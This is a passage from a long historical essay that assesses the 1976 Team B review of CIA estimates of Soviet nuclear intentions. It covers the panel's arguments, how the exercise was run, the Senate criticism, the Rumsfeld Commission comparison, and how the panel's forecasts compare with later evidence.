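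This is sound advice on method whatever one thinks of the conclusions, because an estimate ought to state its assumptions about motives so that readers can challenge them. But the panel handled its own soft evidence poorly. It argued that Communist rulers had to mean what they told their own officials, because the officials would act on it. When Soviet spokesmen told Westerners that a nuclear war would destroy both sides, the panel assumed they were trying to influence foreign opinion. Leonid Brezhnev called nuclear war "unwinnable" and "madness" on several occasions, according to Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*. Under the panel's rule, such statements could hardly ever count against its view.

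### Fighting and winning

Team B had a similar explanation for Soviet caution. It agreed that Moscow had been prudent and had retreated from confrontations with the United States, sometimes humiliatingly, but it attributed this to weakness. Soviet leaders, it said, judged their position by the "correlation of forces", a sum of military strength, economic capacity, political power, social cohesion and morale on each side. The Party was supposed to be careful and gain time when the sum was unfavourable, but had a duty to act once it became favourable and secure its gains before the balance shifted again.

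If Soviet caution came from military weakness, as Team B believed, Soviet conduct should become bolder as Soviet forces grew. Team B thought this change had started, and cited the Soviet Union's threat to intervene alone in the Middle East in October 1973 and its support for one side in the war in Angola.

The panel's central claim was that Moscow was building forces to fight a nuclear war, survive it and dominate what was left. Failing that, the panel thought, Moscow would settle for enough of an advantage to be "less deterred than we from initiating the use of nuclear weapons". The panel believed Soviet leaders had been divided in the 1960s, when Nikita Khrushchev encouraged officers to consider the Western view that nuclear weapons had made general war suicidal. It thought the followers of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who treated war as a continuation of politics, had won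 that debate, and that the build-up had been under way since then.

Team B wrote that Soviet leaders still wanted to avoid nuclear war if they possibly could and preferred other means of spreading their power. It argued that nuclear superiority would protect those means. If Washington no longer dared to threaten escalation, Soviet conventional forces could dominate Europe and Soviet clients could win elsewhere. The panel regarded détente and SALT as parts of the same plan, useful to Moscow because they slowed the American response.

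Team B reasoned that the Soviet military buildup was expensive and risky, that the Soviet economy was disappointing the people who paid for it, and that the West might recognize the threat and reverse the trend. Soviet leaders might therefore want to use their advantage before it faded. The panel warned that, besides the long-range danger, a nearer threat might arise, "cresting, say, in 1980 to 1983". This was an early form of what hawks later called the window of vulnerability. The panel worded the warning tentatively ("the possibility of"), and its reasoning is hard to reconcile with its own paper on the economy, in which it held that economic limits had not restrained Soviet strategic forces.

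### The ten weapons papers

The middle of the report consists of ten short papers on Soviet programmes that the panel thought the NIEs had played down.

| Subject | What Team B argued |
|---|---|
| ICBMs and submarine missiles | Throw-weight, MIRVs and better accuracy showed that Moscow sought clear superiority, including the greatest feasible counterforce ability. |
| Economic limits | Defence had an almost absolute first claim on Soviet resources, so only technology and production capacity would slow the buildup. |
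| Civil defence | Shelters, evacuation plans and protected factories were meant to let Soviet society survive a nuclear war, and the effort was likely to succeed if it continued. |
| Hardened command posts | More than 700 hardened sites indicated a wish to fight a nuclear war, which the panel contrasted with mutual deterrence. |
| Mobile missiles | The Soviet Union could quickly turn the medium-range SS-20 into an ICBM by adding a third stage. |
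| Backfire bomber | The aircraft could reach the United States, so a large fleet would add to the strategic threat. |
| Anti-satellite weapons | Moscow was more determined to build useful ones than the NIEs suggested, and would probably add laser or particle-beam weapons. |
| Anti-submarine warfare | The NIEs had no good basis for their confidence that American missile submarines would stay hidden for ten years. |
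| Missile defence | Soviet research remained vigorous, and the evidence did not prove that Moscow had lost interest after the ABM Treaty. |
| Regional nuclear forces | By moving medium-range missiles and bombers to other estimates, the NIEs hid much of the buildup and misrepresented how Soviet planners saw their forces. |

Several of the papers contain qualifications that one-line summaries leave out. The anti-satellite paper concedes that nobody could determine what the existing system was for, and that each interceptor could attack only one satellite. The panel agreed that the missile defences then in place were as limited as the NIEs had concluded. It also noted that in the 1960s the estimators had sometimes expected new medium-range missiles too soon, the opposite of the underestimation it was criticising.

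The Backfire paper shows the difference most clearly. The agencies were arguing over how far the bomber could fly out and return without refuelling. Most put the distance at about 2,800 nautical miles, while a new CIA study of twelve flights suggested 1,850 to 2,100. Team B thought this hardly mattered, because every Backfire Americans had seen carried a refuelling probe. It added that the US Air Force planned to send the FB-111 against Soviet targets with two refuellings, although that aircraft had a shorter unrefuelled radius than even the lowest estimate for the Backfire.

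The panel conceded that "a case can be made" that Moscow intended the Backfire bomber only for targets around its borders, such as NATO countries and China. The Soviet Union had no large tanker fleet, its crews flew fairly short missions and rarely practised refuelling, and the aircraft were at the wrong bases for attacks on America. The panel answered that a newer aircraft, the Fencer, already covered many NATO targets, and that there might be 500 Backfires by early 1984, too many for regional missions alone. When it wrote, it had seen just over twenty. The list of main findings at the front of the papers describes the bomber's intercontinental capability as clear and omits the concession.

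The paper on the economy began from a real failure by American analysts, who had long put Soviet defence spending at 6 to 8 per cent of national output. Then a source who had seen the 1970 Soviet military budget reported a figure twice their estimate for that year. The panel concluded that the agencies had badly underrated Moscow's willingness to spend. But analysts had already counted the missiles by satellite, so the higher figure meant that each missile cost twice as much. This supports the claim that Soviet leaders gave priority to defence. It also suggests that the economy was less efficient and the burden heavier than Americans had thought, which makes it harder to believe that the burden would never matter.

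The panel's best observation about political pressure is in the same paper. In 1967 the estimators expected economic limits to affect Soviet missile defence, but by 1971 they had dropped the point without citing new evidence. The estimates changed in step with Washington's debates over missile defence and SALT. The panel called this a strong circumstantial case that policy had influenced intelligence. The argument is fair, though it remains circumstantial.

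Team B estimated that the Soviet Union spent about a billion dollars a year on civil defence, and cited a claim in a 1969 Soviet manual that preparation could limit losses to 5 to 8 per cent of the urban population. It noted that the programme had grown just as the ABM Treaty became a prospect. If the treaty left American cities undefended, a Soviet Union with good shelters could hope to survive a war that would destroy the United States. This seriously challenged the view that Moscow had accepted mutual vulnerability. It showed what Soviet planners hoped for, but a manual is poor evidence of how many people would survive. The hardened command posts were even more ambiguous evidence of Soviet intentions, because a government that only wants to retaliate also needs its commanders to survive the first strike.

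### What the panel inferred from missing evidence

The anti-submarine paper mattered most to the wider dispute, because the arms controllers' answer to Nitze relied on submarines that the Soviet Union could not find. The 1975 estimate gave the Soviets "little potential" for detecting and tracking them in the open ocean over the next ten years. Team B replied that Moscow had spent heavily since the mid-1960s on ways to find submarines without using sound, such as detecting their magnetism or wakes. American analysts knew of no working system. The panel wrote that, given the scale of the effort, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It added that this might mean "the Soviets have, in fact, deployed some operational non-acoustic systems" and would deploy more in the next few years.

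This inference is mistaken. Finding no sign of such a system should not make an analyst more confident that it exists, because a navy without one will also show no sign of it. Suppose he thinks there is a one in five chance that the Soviet navy has the system, and that American intelligence would have an even chance of detecting it. If intelligence finds nothing, he should lower his estimate to one in nine. If the Soviets could hide the system perfectly, his estimate should stay at one in five. Heavy spending can raise the estimate, but ten years of heavy spending without a visible result is also what one would expect if the problem is extremely hard.

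The panel also made a better argument. Every estimate since 1971 had admitted that American knowledge of Soviet basic research was seriously deficient, yet the estimators still gave a firm negative forecast covering the next ten years, which was overconfident. The panel added that nobody could forecast Soviet success "with any assurance whatever" until experts with no stake in the answer had reviewed the evidence, much of which the US Navy kept to itself. The paper would have been hard to fault if it had stopped there. It weakened its case further by saying that the NIE implied a zero chance, when the estimators had written "little".

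### Pipes takes the argument to the public

The report was secret, so most readers learned its reasoning from Pipes's article "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War" in *Commentary* (July 1977). Pipes listed five elements of Soviet doctrine: striking first when war is imminent, having more weapons, aiming at the enemy's forces, using all the services together, and defending the homeland. He accused American strategists, who knew that Soviet officers wrote this way, of a tendency "to shrug off this fundamental doctrinal discrepancy" (quoted by the blog Arms Control Wonk, 2012). He reminded his readers that the Soviet Union had lost some 20 million people in the Second World War and emerged a great power, so its leaders might have a different idea of what losses a country could bear.

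That October he told a dinner audience at Harvard that the Soviets would surpass the Americans in almost all aspects of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982, as The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported. His prediction was firmer than anything the panel had written about those years.

Nine years later, in *Team B*, Pipes (1986) blamed scientists for the fact that so many clever people had, in his opinion, misjudged the Soviet threat. In his account, the physicists whom Eisenhower brought into the White House after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 believed that nuclear weapons could have only one rational use. They expected the Soviet Union to reach the same conclusion, just as it would reach the same results in physics. They kept dissenters such as Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, off the president's advisory committee. At Pugwash and similar meetings, Soviet delegates told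 them what they wanted to hear. For example, an American who asked about Soviet civil defence was told that it was meant for China.

In Adler's history, the same meetings are the route by which American ideas reached Moscow. Pipes thought the Soviets had used them to deceive Americans. His account explains why Soviet officers kept writing about victory in their own journals while Soviet scientists talked of stability abroad, but not why the Soviet government signed the ABM Treaty. Pipes pointed to the one missile-defence site the treaty allowed around Moscow, along with Soviet air defences and shelters, as proof that the Soviet government had never agreed to leave its people exposed to nuclear retaliation.

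Pipes quoted a 1975 warning by Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet physicist and dissident, that MIRVs would make a pre-emptive strike advantageous and relatively safe. But the warning helps the arms controllers' case. Sakharov said this of "either side", and he was alarmed that the Vladivostok agreement appeared to legitimise such weapons. The arms controllers' theory of crisis stability leads to the same worry and suggests a stricter treaty as the remedy.

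Pipes also claimed that events inside the government had vindicated the panel. In an interview for WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, he said that the Carter administration first rejected Team B's conclusion that Moscow had a war-fighting strategy. A review set up by Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, then reached a very similar conclusion. In 1980 Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which called for American forces able to fight a nuclear war at several levels and deny the Soviet Union anything it could call victory. This is good evidence that informed people who were not hawks came to accept the panel's description of Soviet military doctrine. The directive was based on the judgment that Soviet leaders could still be deterred if the United States threatened the things they valued.

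In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy reprinted excerpts from Team B (1976) with an introduction that lists the panel's complaints, including mirror-imaging and viewing each weapon in isolation, and concludes that some of these faults persist in American assessments of adversaries. The claim is plausible, since any analyst can make these mistakes about any country, but the introduction gives no recent example, so readers cannot tell which assessments it means. The editors also cut the panel's account of how its members were chosen and how little time they had.

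### How a state would fight and whether it wants war

Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, makes the main logical objection to Team B's case in *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007). He separates two questions that Team B treated as one: how the Soviet armed forces would fight a nuclear war, and what the political leadership wanted. Hardly anyone disputed that Soviet military doctrine was offensive and aimed at the greatest possible advantage. On the political leadership, however, Betts finds many more signs that it was determined to avoid nuclear war at almost any cost. In his view, Pipes compared Soviet military plans with American political aims, and what Soviet officers told each other with what American officials told the public.

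A fair comparison would set Soviet war plans against American ones. American officials talked about assured destruction, but since the early 1960s their war plans had assigned a large share of warheads to Soviet military targets. The plans also included options for striking first if an attack seemed imminent. A Soviet analyst who applied Team B's method to them could have concluded that the United States meant to fight and win a nuclear war.

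The objection greatly weakens the weapons papers. A government that hoped to profit from a nuclear war would build hardened command posts, shelters and accurate missiles, but so would one that dreaded such a war and wanted to come through it as well as possible. Ermarth, who had briefed the panel, described the Soviet Union as the second kind of government. In his account, Soviet planners wanted to be able to survive and defeat the main enemy if deterrence failed, and they believed that striving for this would help prevent war.

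Team B had anticipated part of this. It wrote that Soviet leaders saw deterrence and war-fighting as complementary, and it criticised the NIEs for treating them as alternatives. It could also reply that doctrine is dangerous even when political aims are defensive. A general staff that plans to strike first once war looks imminent may wrongly conclude that it is. Schelling's reciprocal fear affects even governments that want peace. The SS-18 was therefore dangerous either way, but the remedy depended on Soviet motives. If Moscow was afraid, Washington could reduce the danger by protecting its own missiles and negotiating limits on the most threatening ones, whereas only greater American strength would keep Moscow cautious if it was waiting for an opening.

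The panel needed evidence about political decisions to choose between these, but it mostly offered ideology. It conceded that Soviet policy was running into many difficulties and had an often spotty record, but it treated the ultimate aim as settled since 1917. Pipes held to that view in War and Peace in the Nuclear Age's *Interview with Richard Pipes* (1986), where he said again that the Soviet Union basically strove for global hegemony.

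The last two cases were recent. In October 1973 Brezhnev wrote to Nixon that if the United States would not join him in enforcing a ceasefire between Israel and Egypt, he would have to consider acting alone. The threat was real, but it came after Israel had violated the ceasefire and while an Egyptian army was surrounded. In Angola, Moscow backed a Cuban expedition in a country where Congress had just refused to let the United States compete. Both episodes fit the panel's rule that Soviet leaders would press harder as the balance shifted in their favor, but they fit equally well with the "prudent opportunism" that, by the panel's own account, the NIEs had attributed to Moscow all along.

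## Was the Team B exercise a fair test?

Team B described its mandate as deciding whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates allowed. A panel of known hawks was always likely to say yes, so President Ford could learn very little from the answer alone. The panel's arguments could still have been useful if someone had tested them properly. The letters and minutes of 1975 and 1976 show in some detail how far anyone tested them.

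### The board's complaint

On the afternoon of 8 August 1975 the PFIAB met Ford in the Cabinet Room. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975), its chairman, Admiral George Anderson, said the board had found problems with the 1974 strategic estimate and gave Ford a paper about it. That morning Kissinger had warned Ford that the board was overdoing the subject a bit, though he agreed that the estimates could be better, according to a note in the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*.

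In 1974 the agencies thought it extremely unlikely that Soviet leaders would believe, within ten years, that they could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. Anderson (1975), in *Letter to Mr. President From George W. Anderson Jr*, called the estimate seriously misleading and complacent. He argued that the evidence was too thin for such confidence about the accuracy of Soviet missiles, the safety of American submarines or the chances of American bombers against Soviet air defences. He also complained that the estimators had averaged the best and worst cases for missile accuracy when the data could support either.

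The board's preferred remedy was competitive analysis, but Anderson also suggested that the agencies write two briefs, one making the best case that the United States faced a serious problem and the other making the best case that it did not. The exercise that followed produced only the brief arguing that the problem was serious.

Proposals for outside review predated Team B. *Breaking the ONE* (Pulcini, 2022) treats the exercise as one episode in a long quarrel over the estimates. In 1966 Henry Owen of the State Department proposed that a group of inside and outside experts reconsider Soviet intentions before Johnson decided on missile defence. Spurgeon Keeny, on the White House staff, dismissed this as "another Gaither panel", because the 1957 committee had greatly overestimated Soviet nuclear strength.

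### Colby's resistance and Bush's consent

Colby answered Ford on 21 November 1975, after Ford had dismissed him but before Bush took over. George Carver, his deputy for estimates, circulated the reply to the agencies as *DCI Comments on NSC Staff and PFIAB Proposals* (1975). The White House had drafted a plan for an independent group to examine anti-submarine warfare and ICBM accuracy. Colby could not see how an ad hoc group would do this more thoroughly than the agencies, which already consulted outside specialists. He wrote that such a group could certainly describe alarming things the Soviets might build, but that an estimate also had to include how likely they were. He asked the board to read the 1975 estimate before going further.

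The agencies had just spent a day debating the disputed parts of that estimate. Minutes of the United States Intelligence Board, the committee of agency heads, list seven presentations, including one on whether Moscow sought some form of superiority. The agencies had therefore considered Team B's main question, but everyone in the room belonged to the system that the president's intelligence advisory board was criticising.

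The board met the estimators on 4 December. Howard Stoertz, who was in charge of the estimate, had planned to speak for about 45 minutes, according to his notes for the *Briefing on NIE 11-3/8-75* (1975). Edward Teller and John Foster, a former director of Pentagon research, interrupted him and he never finished. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* reports the argument almost speaker by speaker. Teller objected that three sentences in the estimate did not convey enough anxiety. But Leo Cherne, who would soon succeed Anderson as chairman, could not believe that the estimate would leave any reader tranquil about the Soviet threat. Robert Galvin privately called it an excellent job.

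The sharpest technical dispute was over the physicist Albert Latter's method for working out the accuracy of the SS-9, an older heavy missile. The agencies had examined and rejected the method. Teller thought it improper to leave out a result that mattered as much as an eightfold increase in warhead power. Foster wanted the estimate to state the best and worst cases the data would support. Carver replied that a president also needs to know which is most likely.

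Galvin, Teller and Foster renewed the request in a report that reached Carver at the end of April 1976. Carver wrote in the CIA's *PFIAB Study* (1976), a memorandum to two senior colleagues, that some board members probably wanted outsiders involved so that the package would include every worst case anyone could think of. He quoted the report's statement that whether a technical judgment was correct mattered less than whether the document showed a busy official the range of threats. Carver warned that a president who received only possibilities would be at the mercy of "technical shamans" and unable to tell which to believe.

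Carver nevertheless advised against looking defensive and thought several of the proposals worth trying. He met Galvin in Chicago on 12 May and then drafted the terms himself. On 26 May Bush wrote on Carver's covering note, "Let her fly!! OK". *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, a 2004 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, says Bush gave in to pressure from Ford. Bush may have felt such pressure, but Carver's papers show a bargain in which the CIA accepted the experiment and wrote the rules.

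### The agreed procedure

*Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*, signed by Cherne, listed twelve rules for the exercise. The agencies would write the 1976 estimate as usual. On each of three issues, a B Team of experts who had no part in the estimate would study the same information and finish its draft at the same time as the agencies. The two sides would then exchange drafts, meet to defend them, revise them if they wished and comment in writing on each other's work. The rules twice forbade any attempt at compromise. A panel of senior officials who used the estimates would then review the whole experiment.

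These rules were good but incomplete. They gave the challengers equal access and required both sides to answer criticism. But they did not require the members of a B Team to hold a range of views, and they did not define what a team had to prove.

The issues also changed after the 1975 plan, which had named two technical subjects, ICBM accuracy and anti-submarine warfare. The 1976 exercise kept ICBM accuracy, replaced anti-submarine warfare with low-altitude air defence, and added Soviet strategic objectives, a question that no satellite or missile test could settle.

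### August to December 1976

Pipes's panel first met on 18 August. According to the CIA's minutes, *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), he told the others that the board had set no fixed mandate. The members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, although their full library of documents would not be ready until the following Monday. Some of them already knew the estimates well. Daniel Graham, for example, had run the Defense Intelligence Agency. The members had plainly chosen a side before they studied the evidence together, though their early agreement does not prove that they ignored it.

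The timetable was tight. The twelve weeks ran from mid-August, most members could work only a few days a week, and Pipes planned to write the draft between 17 and 24 September. The members considered sending it to Wohlstetter, Teller and Foster for comment. Teller and Foster sat on the committee that had asked for the exercise, so two of its sponsors might have helped to improve one side's draft.

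The members did argue among themselves. Graham said the Soviets were building forces to fight a war, with deterrence as a side benefit. General John Vogt disagreed, and thought the Soviets would rather avoid war and use their strength to keep the United States from defending its allies. At the same meeting, Graham warned against forcing intelligence to prove a negative, but the panel ignored this good advice in its anti-submarine paper. Nobody on the panel held a view close to Garthoff's, that Soviet leaders had accepted mutual deterrence.

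The technical panels had narrower questions. Roland Herbst told a joint meeting on 9 September that his accuracy panel believed Soviet guidance instruments were better than the estimate indicated. He admitted that there were no data on the guidance of the SS-18 and SS-19. The air defence specialists said they had more data than they could evaluate in the time available.

After the first drafts were complete, each B Team formally met the agency analysts. Pipes and Nitze took part in the early November session on objectives, facing analysts who were mostly much younger and less practised in debate. One of the analysts later told the historian Anne Cahn that people like Nitze "ate us for lunch". The outcome reflected skill in debate, which has little to do with understanding the Politburo.

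### The leaks and the missing verdict

The Boston Globe disclosed the exercise in October, while the teams were still at work. On 2 December Pipes's panel discussed how to reach a wider audience. The CIA had refused to declassify the report, so Pipes suggested asking the board to circulate it widely, publishing articles that used no secret information, or filing a Freedom of Information Act request. Paul Wolfowitz worried that others would leak selected passages to discredit the panel.

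The quarrel became public on 26 December, when The New York Times published an account by David Binder. Two days later Hal Ford, a Senate staff member and former CIA estimator, met agency officials to prepare a memorandum for Senator Adlai Stevenson. The CIA's *Meeting With Hal Ford* (1976) describes him as well aware that the panel's charter and its members' inclinations both predisposed it to criticise. The Senate investigators never identified the leaker. Team B's members wanted publicity, but they discussed only legal ways of getting it, so their wish for it is not evidence that they were the source.

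The press account included a claim that the panel had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees", but the Senate committee called this incorrect. In briefing notes, the CIA said the panel had little effect on the harsher tone of the new estimates, which it attributed to accumulating evidence. Cherne had already found the 1975 estimate, written before the B Team existed, noticeably more anxious in tone than the one before, which supports the CIA's explanation. But the board had sent its complaint three months before that estimate appeared, so some of the change could have been a response to pressure.

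Nobody properly judged the exercise before the administration changed. On 12 January 1977, according to the CIA's *Status of the A Team* (1977), the agencies were still writing their comments on Team B's report and nobody had yet convened the panel of senior officials. Eight days later Bush and Ford's national security adviser, who were supposed to help choose the panel, left office. Carter soon abolished the PFIAB.

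A staff that reviewed the agencies' work drafted an assessment in February, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977). The reviewers wrote that the organisers had deliberately picked critics in the hope that they would document a darker view, but that the panel had asserted one without documenting it. They rejected the charge that estimators had shaded their judgments to suit policy. After reading the estimates back to 1960, however, they upheld much of the criticism, including the charge of mirror-imaging. They found reasonable support for only about half of the comparisons of American and Soviet strength in several recent estimates. Because the reviewers worked for the organisation under attack, their concessions are good evidence that a lopsided panel can find real faults.

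### The Senate report

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its findings in February 1978. It considered outside review legitimate and thought earlier estimates would have benefited from it. Its main criticism was that Bush and the board had chosen a panel on Soviet objectives whose members all came from one part of the range of opinion, which made the result "predetermined". The panel had also spent much of its time attacking old estimates, although Bush and the board had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate.

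The committee also blamed the agencies, which had sent relatively junior specialists to face prestigious and articulate opponents, and supervision of the panel had been fairly loose. It rejected the description of the exercise as hawks against doves, because the agencies' own analysts held a wide range of views. The two technical panels had worked better. Both sides gave ground there, and the committee thought these panels had clearly made a constructive contribution.

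The committee declined to judge whose view of the Soviet Union was correct, so its praise for the technical panels applied only to how they worked. One of them, the accuracy panel, turned out to be wrong. Good procedure makes errors easier to find, but two careful groups can still both have too little evidence to get the answer right.

### Hart, Moynihan and Wallop

Hart, one of three senators who added separate views, called competitive analysis "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He noted that agencies could already record dissents and that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than either the CIA or the State Department. He also wrote that the exercise had intimidated people who held more balanced views. He is persuasive about the motives of some board members, who were objecting to a conclusion when they complained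 about missing "anxiety." But he gave no example of an analyst who had changed a judgment out of fear, though such cases would be hard to document.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, thought it absurd to object that critics disagreed with the people they were criticising. A similar exercise in 1962, he wrote, would have needed analysts who had doubted the missile gap. Committees tend towards consensus, and people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it biased. He proposed judging each side by how well it had explained and predicted events, and thought the estimates of the previous dozen years had mostly failed.

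Moynihan was right that challenging a view requires people who disagree with it. But a panel chosen for its disagreement is better at finding arguments than at showing who is right. Suppose the hawks' view of Soviet aims had an even chance of being true. If a panel of hawks would report a strong case for that view 95 per cent of the time when it was true and 90 per cent of the time when it was false, its report should raise the probability only from 50 to about 51 per cent. If a mixed panel would reach the same conclusion 80 per cent of the time when the view was true and 30 per cent when it was false, its report should raise the probability to about 73 per cent. Readers of Team B's report could therefore learn little from the fact that ten hawks agreed, and had to weigh the arguments one by one.

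Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, attacked the committee's refusal to judge which estimate was right. He argued that an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy, so nobody can compare two estimates while ignoring that question. He suspected that the committee had judged anyway by depicting Team B as a narrow group with fixed ideas.

His objection is strong for past estimates. The committee's staff had examined the estimates back to 1959, and by 1978 anyone could compare the old forecasts of missile numbers with the actual numbers. His objection is weaker for forecasts reaching into the mid-1980s and for Soviet intentions, which nobody could check in 1978. For those, the committee could only ask whether the method had a fair chance of exposing errors.

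### Pressure without orders

Hart's charge leaves open who applied the political pressure, since these papers show little sign that Ford asked anyone for a particular conclusion. The political scientist Joshua Rovner's account does not depend on such a request. His *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (2008) distinguishes direct politicisation, in which leaders push analysts towards an answer, from indirect politicisation, in which they send quieter signals or arrange the process so that a convenient answer becomes more likely. Ford had committed himself to détente, and in the spring of 1976 Ronald Reagan was attacking it in the Republican primaries. By letting hawks examine the secret evidence, Ford could appease them without ordering the CIA to change its analysis. In a later book, which Pulcini cites, Rovner concludes that the panel's politicised membership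 negated any benefits the exercise might have had.

This fits the timing of Bush's consent, but it explains the board's behaviour less well. The board was already unhappy with the estimates by the end of the Johnson administration, and Anderson's letter came months before the first primary. Several members seem simply to have believed the estimates were wrong. Rovner's judgment on the benefits also looks too harsh, because the agencies' own reviewers upheld many of the panel's criticisms.

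### What a fair exercise would need

Anderson had proposed part of the answer in 1975, when he asked for the best case on each side. Wallop, who defended Team B, made a similar proposal for separate teams that would each argue what the evidence seemed to show. In 1976 a second panel with Garthoff or someone like him could have had the same files and twelve weeks. The agencies' estimate was no substitute for such a panel, because the agencies had to say what was most likely, while Team B was free to argue one side.

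Having two briefs would not solve Carver's problem of the shamans. Someone who belongs to neither side has to judge how likely each account is, explain why, and stay in office long enough to do both. Each team should also make forecasts that can be checked against events. Team B occasionally did, as when it wrote that there might be 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but a claim such as "seeks superiority" is too vague to score. Choosing speakers of similar rank for both sides would have prevented the mismatch in November. An agreed public summary would have left less for a leaker to distort, and Hart wanted the Director of Central Intelligence to release more material regularly.

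In *Recommendations of Team 'B'*, Pipes, Van Cleave and colleagues proposed a new outside adversary team perhaps every second year, with different members each time. They also wanted every major estimate to include a review of earlier forecasts by analysts who had not written them, which would have largely met Wallop's objection. But they wanted the adversary team's report to go straight to the president and the agencies to criticise it only afterwards, so he could have read the team's criticisms without the agencies' reply.

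Congress tried a different arrangement twenty years later. In 1995 the intelligence agencies estimated that, over the next fifteen years, no country other than the established nuclear powers would build a missile able to reach the mainland United States. Republicans who wanted missile defences objected, and Congress created a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, who had been Ford's Secretary of Defense during the Team B exercise.

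| | Team B on Soviet objectives, 1976 | Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Bush and the PFIAB | Republican leaders in Congress put forward six members, Democratic leaders three |
| Range of views | Hawks only | Mostly hawks, with some sceptics of missile defence |
| Access | The same secret information as the agencies | Secret information from all the agencies, guaranteed by law |
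| Time | Twelve weeks | Six months |
| Report | Secret, then partly leaked | Unanimous, with a published summary |

Paul Wolfowitz served on both Team B and the Rumsfeld Commission. But the commission also included Richard Garwin, a physicist and prominent critic of missile defence, and he signed its report. His agreement was stronger evidence for the findings than a hawk's would have been, because he did not want to help the case for a defence system and said publicly that the findings did not justify building one.

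The commission concluded in July 1998 that North Korea or Iran could threaten the United States within about five years of deciding to, perhaps with little warning. Six weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The rocket failed to put a satellite into orbit, but its third stage surprised the agencies. In their next estimate, in 1999, the agencies gave more space to what countries could build, in addition to what they probably would build.

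The commission's membership was better balanced, but the commission again described what an adversary could do without saying how likely it was, the same problem that had divided Foster and Carver in 1975. North Korea first tested an ICBM in 2017, nineteen years after the report. Even that delay does not settle whether the commission was right, because it counted its five years from a decision that outsiders might never see.

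## What later evidence shows about Soviet forces and intentions

In 1978 Malcolm Wallop complained that the Senate committee had compared two estimates without asking which one was accurate. That question is much easier to answer now, because the dates for which Team B and the intelligence agencies made forecasts have all passed and the CIA has declassified most of its old estimates. Researchers have also obtained Soviet missile records and interviewed officers who had planned for nuclear war.

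Raymond Garthoff compared the forecasts with the results in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a long chapter on the agencies' record. He was not a neutral judge, since he had argued in 1978 that Soviet leaders accepted mutual deterrence, but the number of bombers a country built is fairly easy to check. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) gives figures from Soviet archives on missile accuracy and the SS-16, a mobile ICBM.

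### The forecasts and the results

| Subject | Team B's claim in 1976 | The agencies' view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984, enough to add to the strategic threat | The CIA expected it to fly against targets near Soviet borders; the Air Force stressed its longer reach | 235 by 1984, mainly for targets near Soviet borders |
| SS-20 missile | Moscow could quickly give it intercontinental range and would keep that option | A replacement for older medium-range missiles | No conversions |
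| SS-16 missile | The programme would continue apace | A small programme, with no mobile version if there was a SALT II | None in service |
| Civil defence | Likely to hold losses to an acceptable level if the effort continued | Unable to prevent massive casualties | No test in war; CIA studies put immediate deaths at 15 to 85 million |
| Anti-submarine warfare | Moscow might already have working systems that did not rely on sound | Little potential for finding submarines in the open ocean within ten years | No such threat appeared |
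| Military spending in 1970 | Twice the agencies' estimate | Accepted the higher figure by 1976 | Team B was right about the error |
| Spending after 1976 | The civilian economy would not hold back strategic forces | Growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year | Growth of about 2 per cent, with weapons purchases almost flat |
| Accuracy of the first MIRVed ICBMs | The B Team on accuracy thought them better than the agencies did | A CEP of 470 metres, later about 400 | 650 to 700 metres |

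Team B's forecast of 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 was the easiest to check, and it was more than twice the real number. Team B had seen just over twenty of the bombers in late 1976, so the Soviet Union would have had to build about 65 a year to reach 500. When Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, he assured Carter that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year. At that rate from late 1976, it would have had roughly 235 by early 1984.

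The panel's claim about the SS-20 is harder to judge because it mostly described what the Soviet Union could do, which can be true even if the Soviet Union never did it. The panel did make a forecast about the SS-16, whose first two stages were the same as the SS-20's, and it was wrong. But Podvig found that in the mid-1970s Soviet planners wanted about 260 SS-16s by 1985, so Team B had some reason to doubt that Moscow wanted only a small force. Soviet officials then decided that the missile was unsatisfactory and gave it up in the SALT II negotiations, much as the agencies had expected.

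Both sides were partly right about civil defence. In the 1976 estimate the agencies admitted that the Soviet programme was "more extensive and better developed than we had previously understood". A few years later the CIA calculated that an American attack would immediately kill about 85 million people if the Soviets had made little or no preparation, 60 million if people filled the urban shelters, and 15 million if the authorities had also evacuated the cities. A full evacuation could therefore have saved tens of millions of lives. But even then the CIA expected 40 million dead and injured, four times the limit that Team B said the Soviets were aiming for, and it counted only immediate casualties. Evacuating every large city would also have taken days and given the United States warning.

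The panel was right that the agencies had badly underestimated Soviet military spending, an error the panel traced back ten to twelve years. But according to Garthoff, Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of that spending and would not speed it up again for nine years. The panel got this wrong, and the agencies missed it too. In 1982 CIA analysts discovered that spending had grown by only about 2 per cent a year since 1976. They told Congress in 1983, and Reagan's Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, stopped citing the spending gap.

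The economy is not the only possible reason Soviet military purchases stopped growing. Team B had written that only technology and production capacity would limit Soviet forces, and either could have caused the slowdown. But Team B had also described Soviet national output as "large and expanding" when growth was already weakening.

### The agencies' own record

The agencies made their worst forecasts before Team B existed. Wohlstetter had counted the incorrect forecasts in the Pentagon's reports to Congress. The secret estimates, which Garthoff reviewed year by year, were no more accurate.

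| Year of estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
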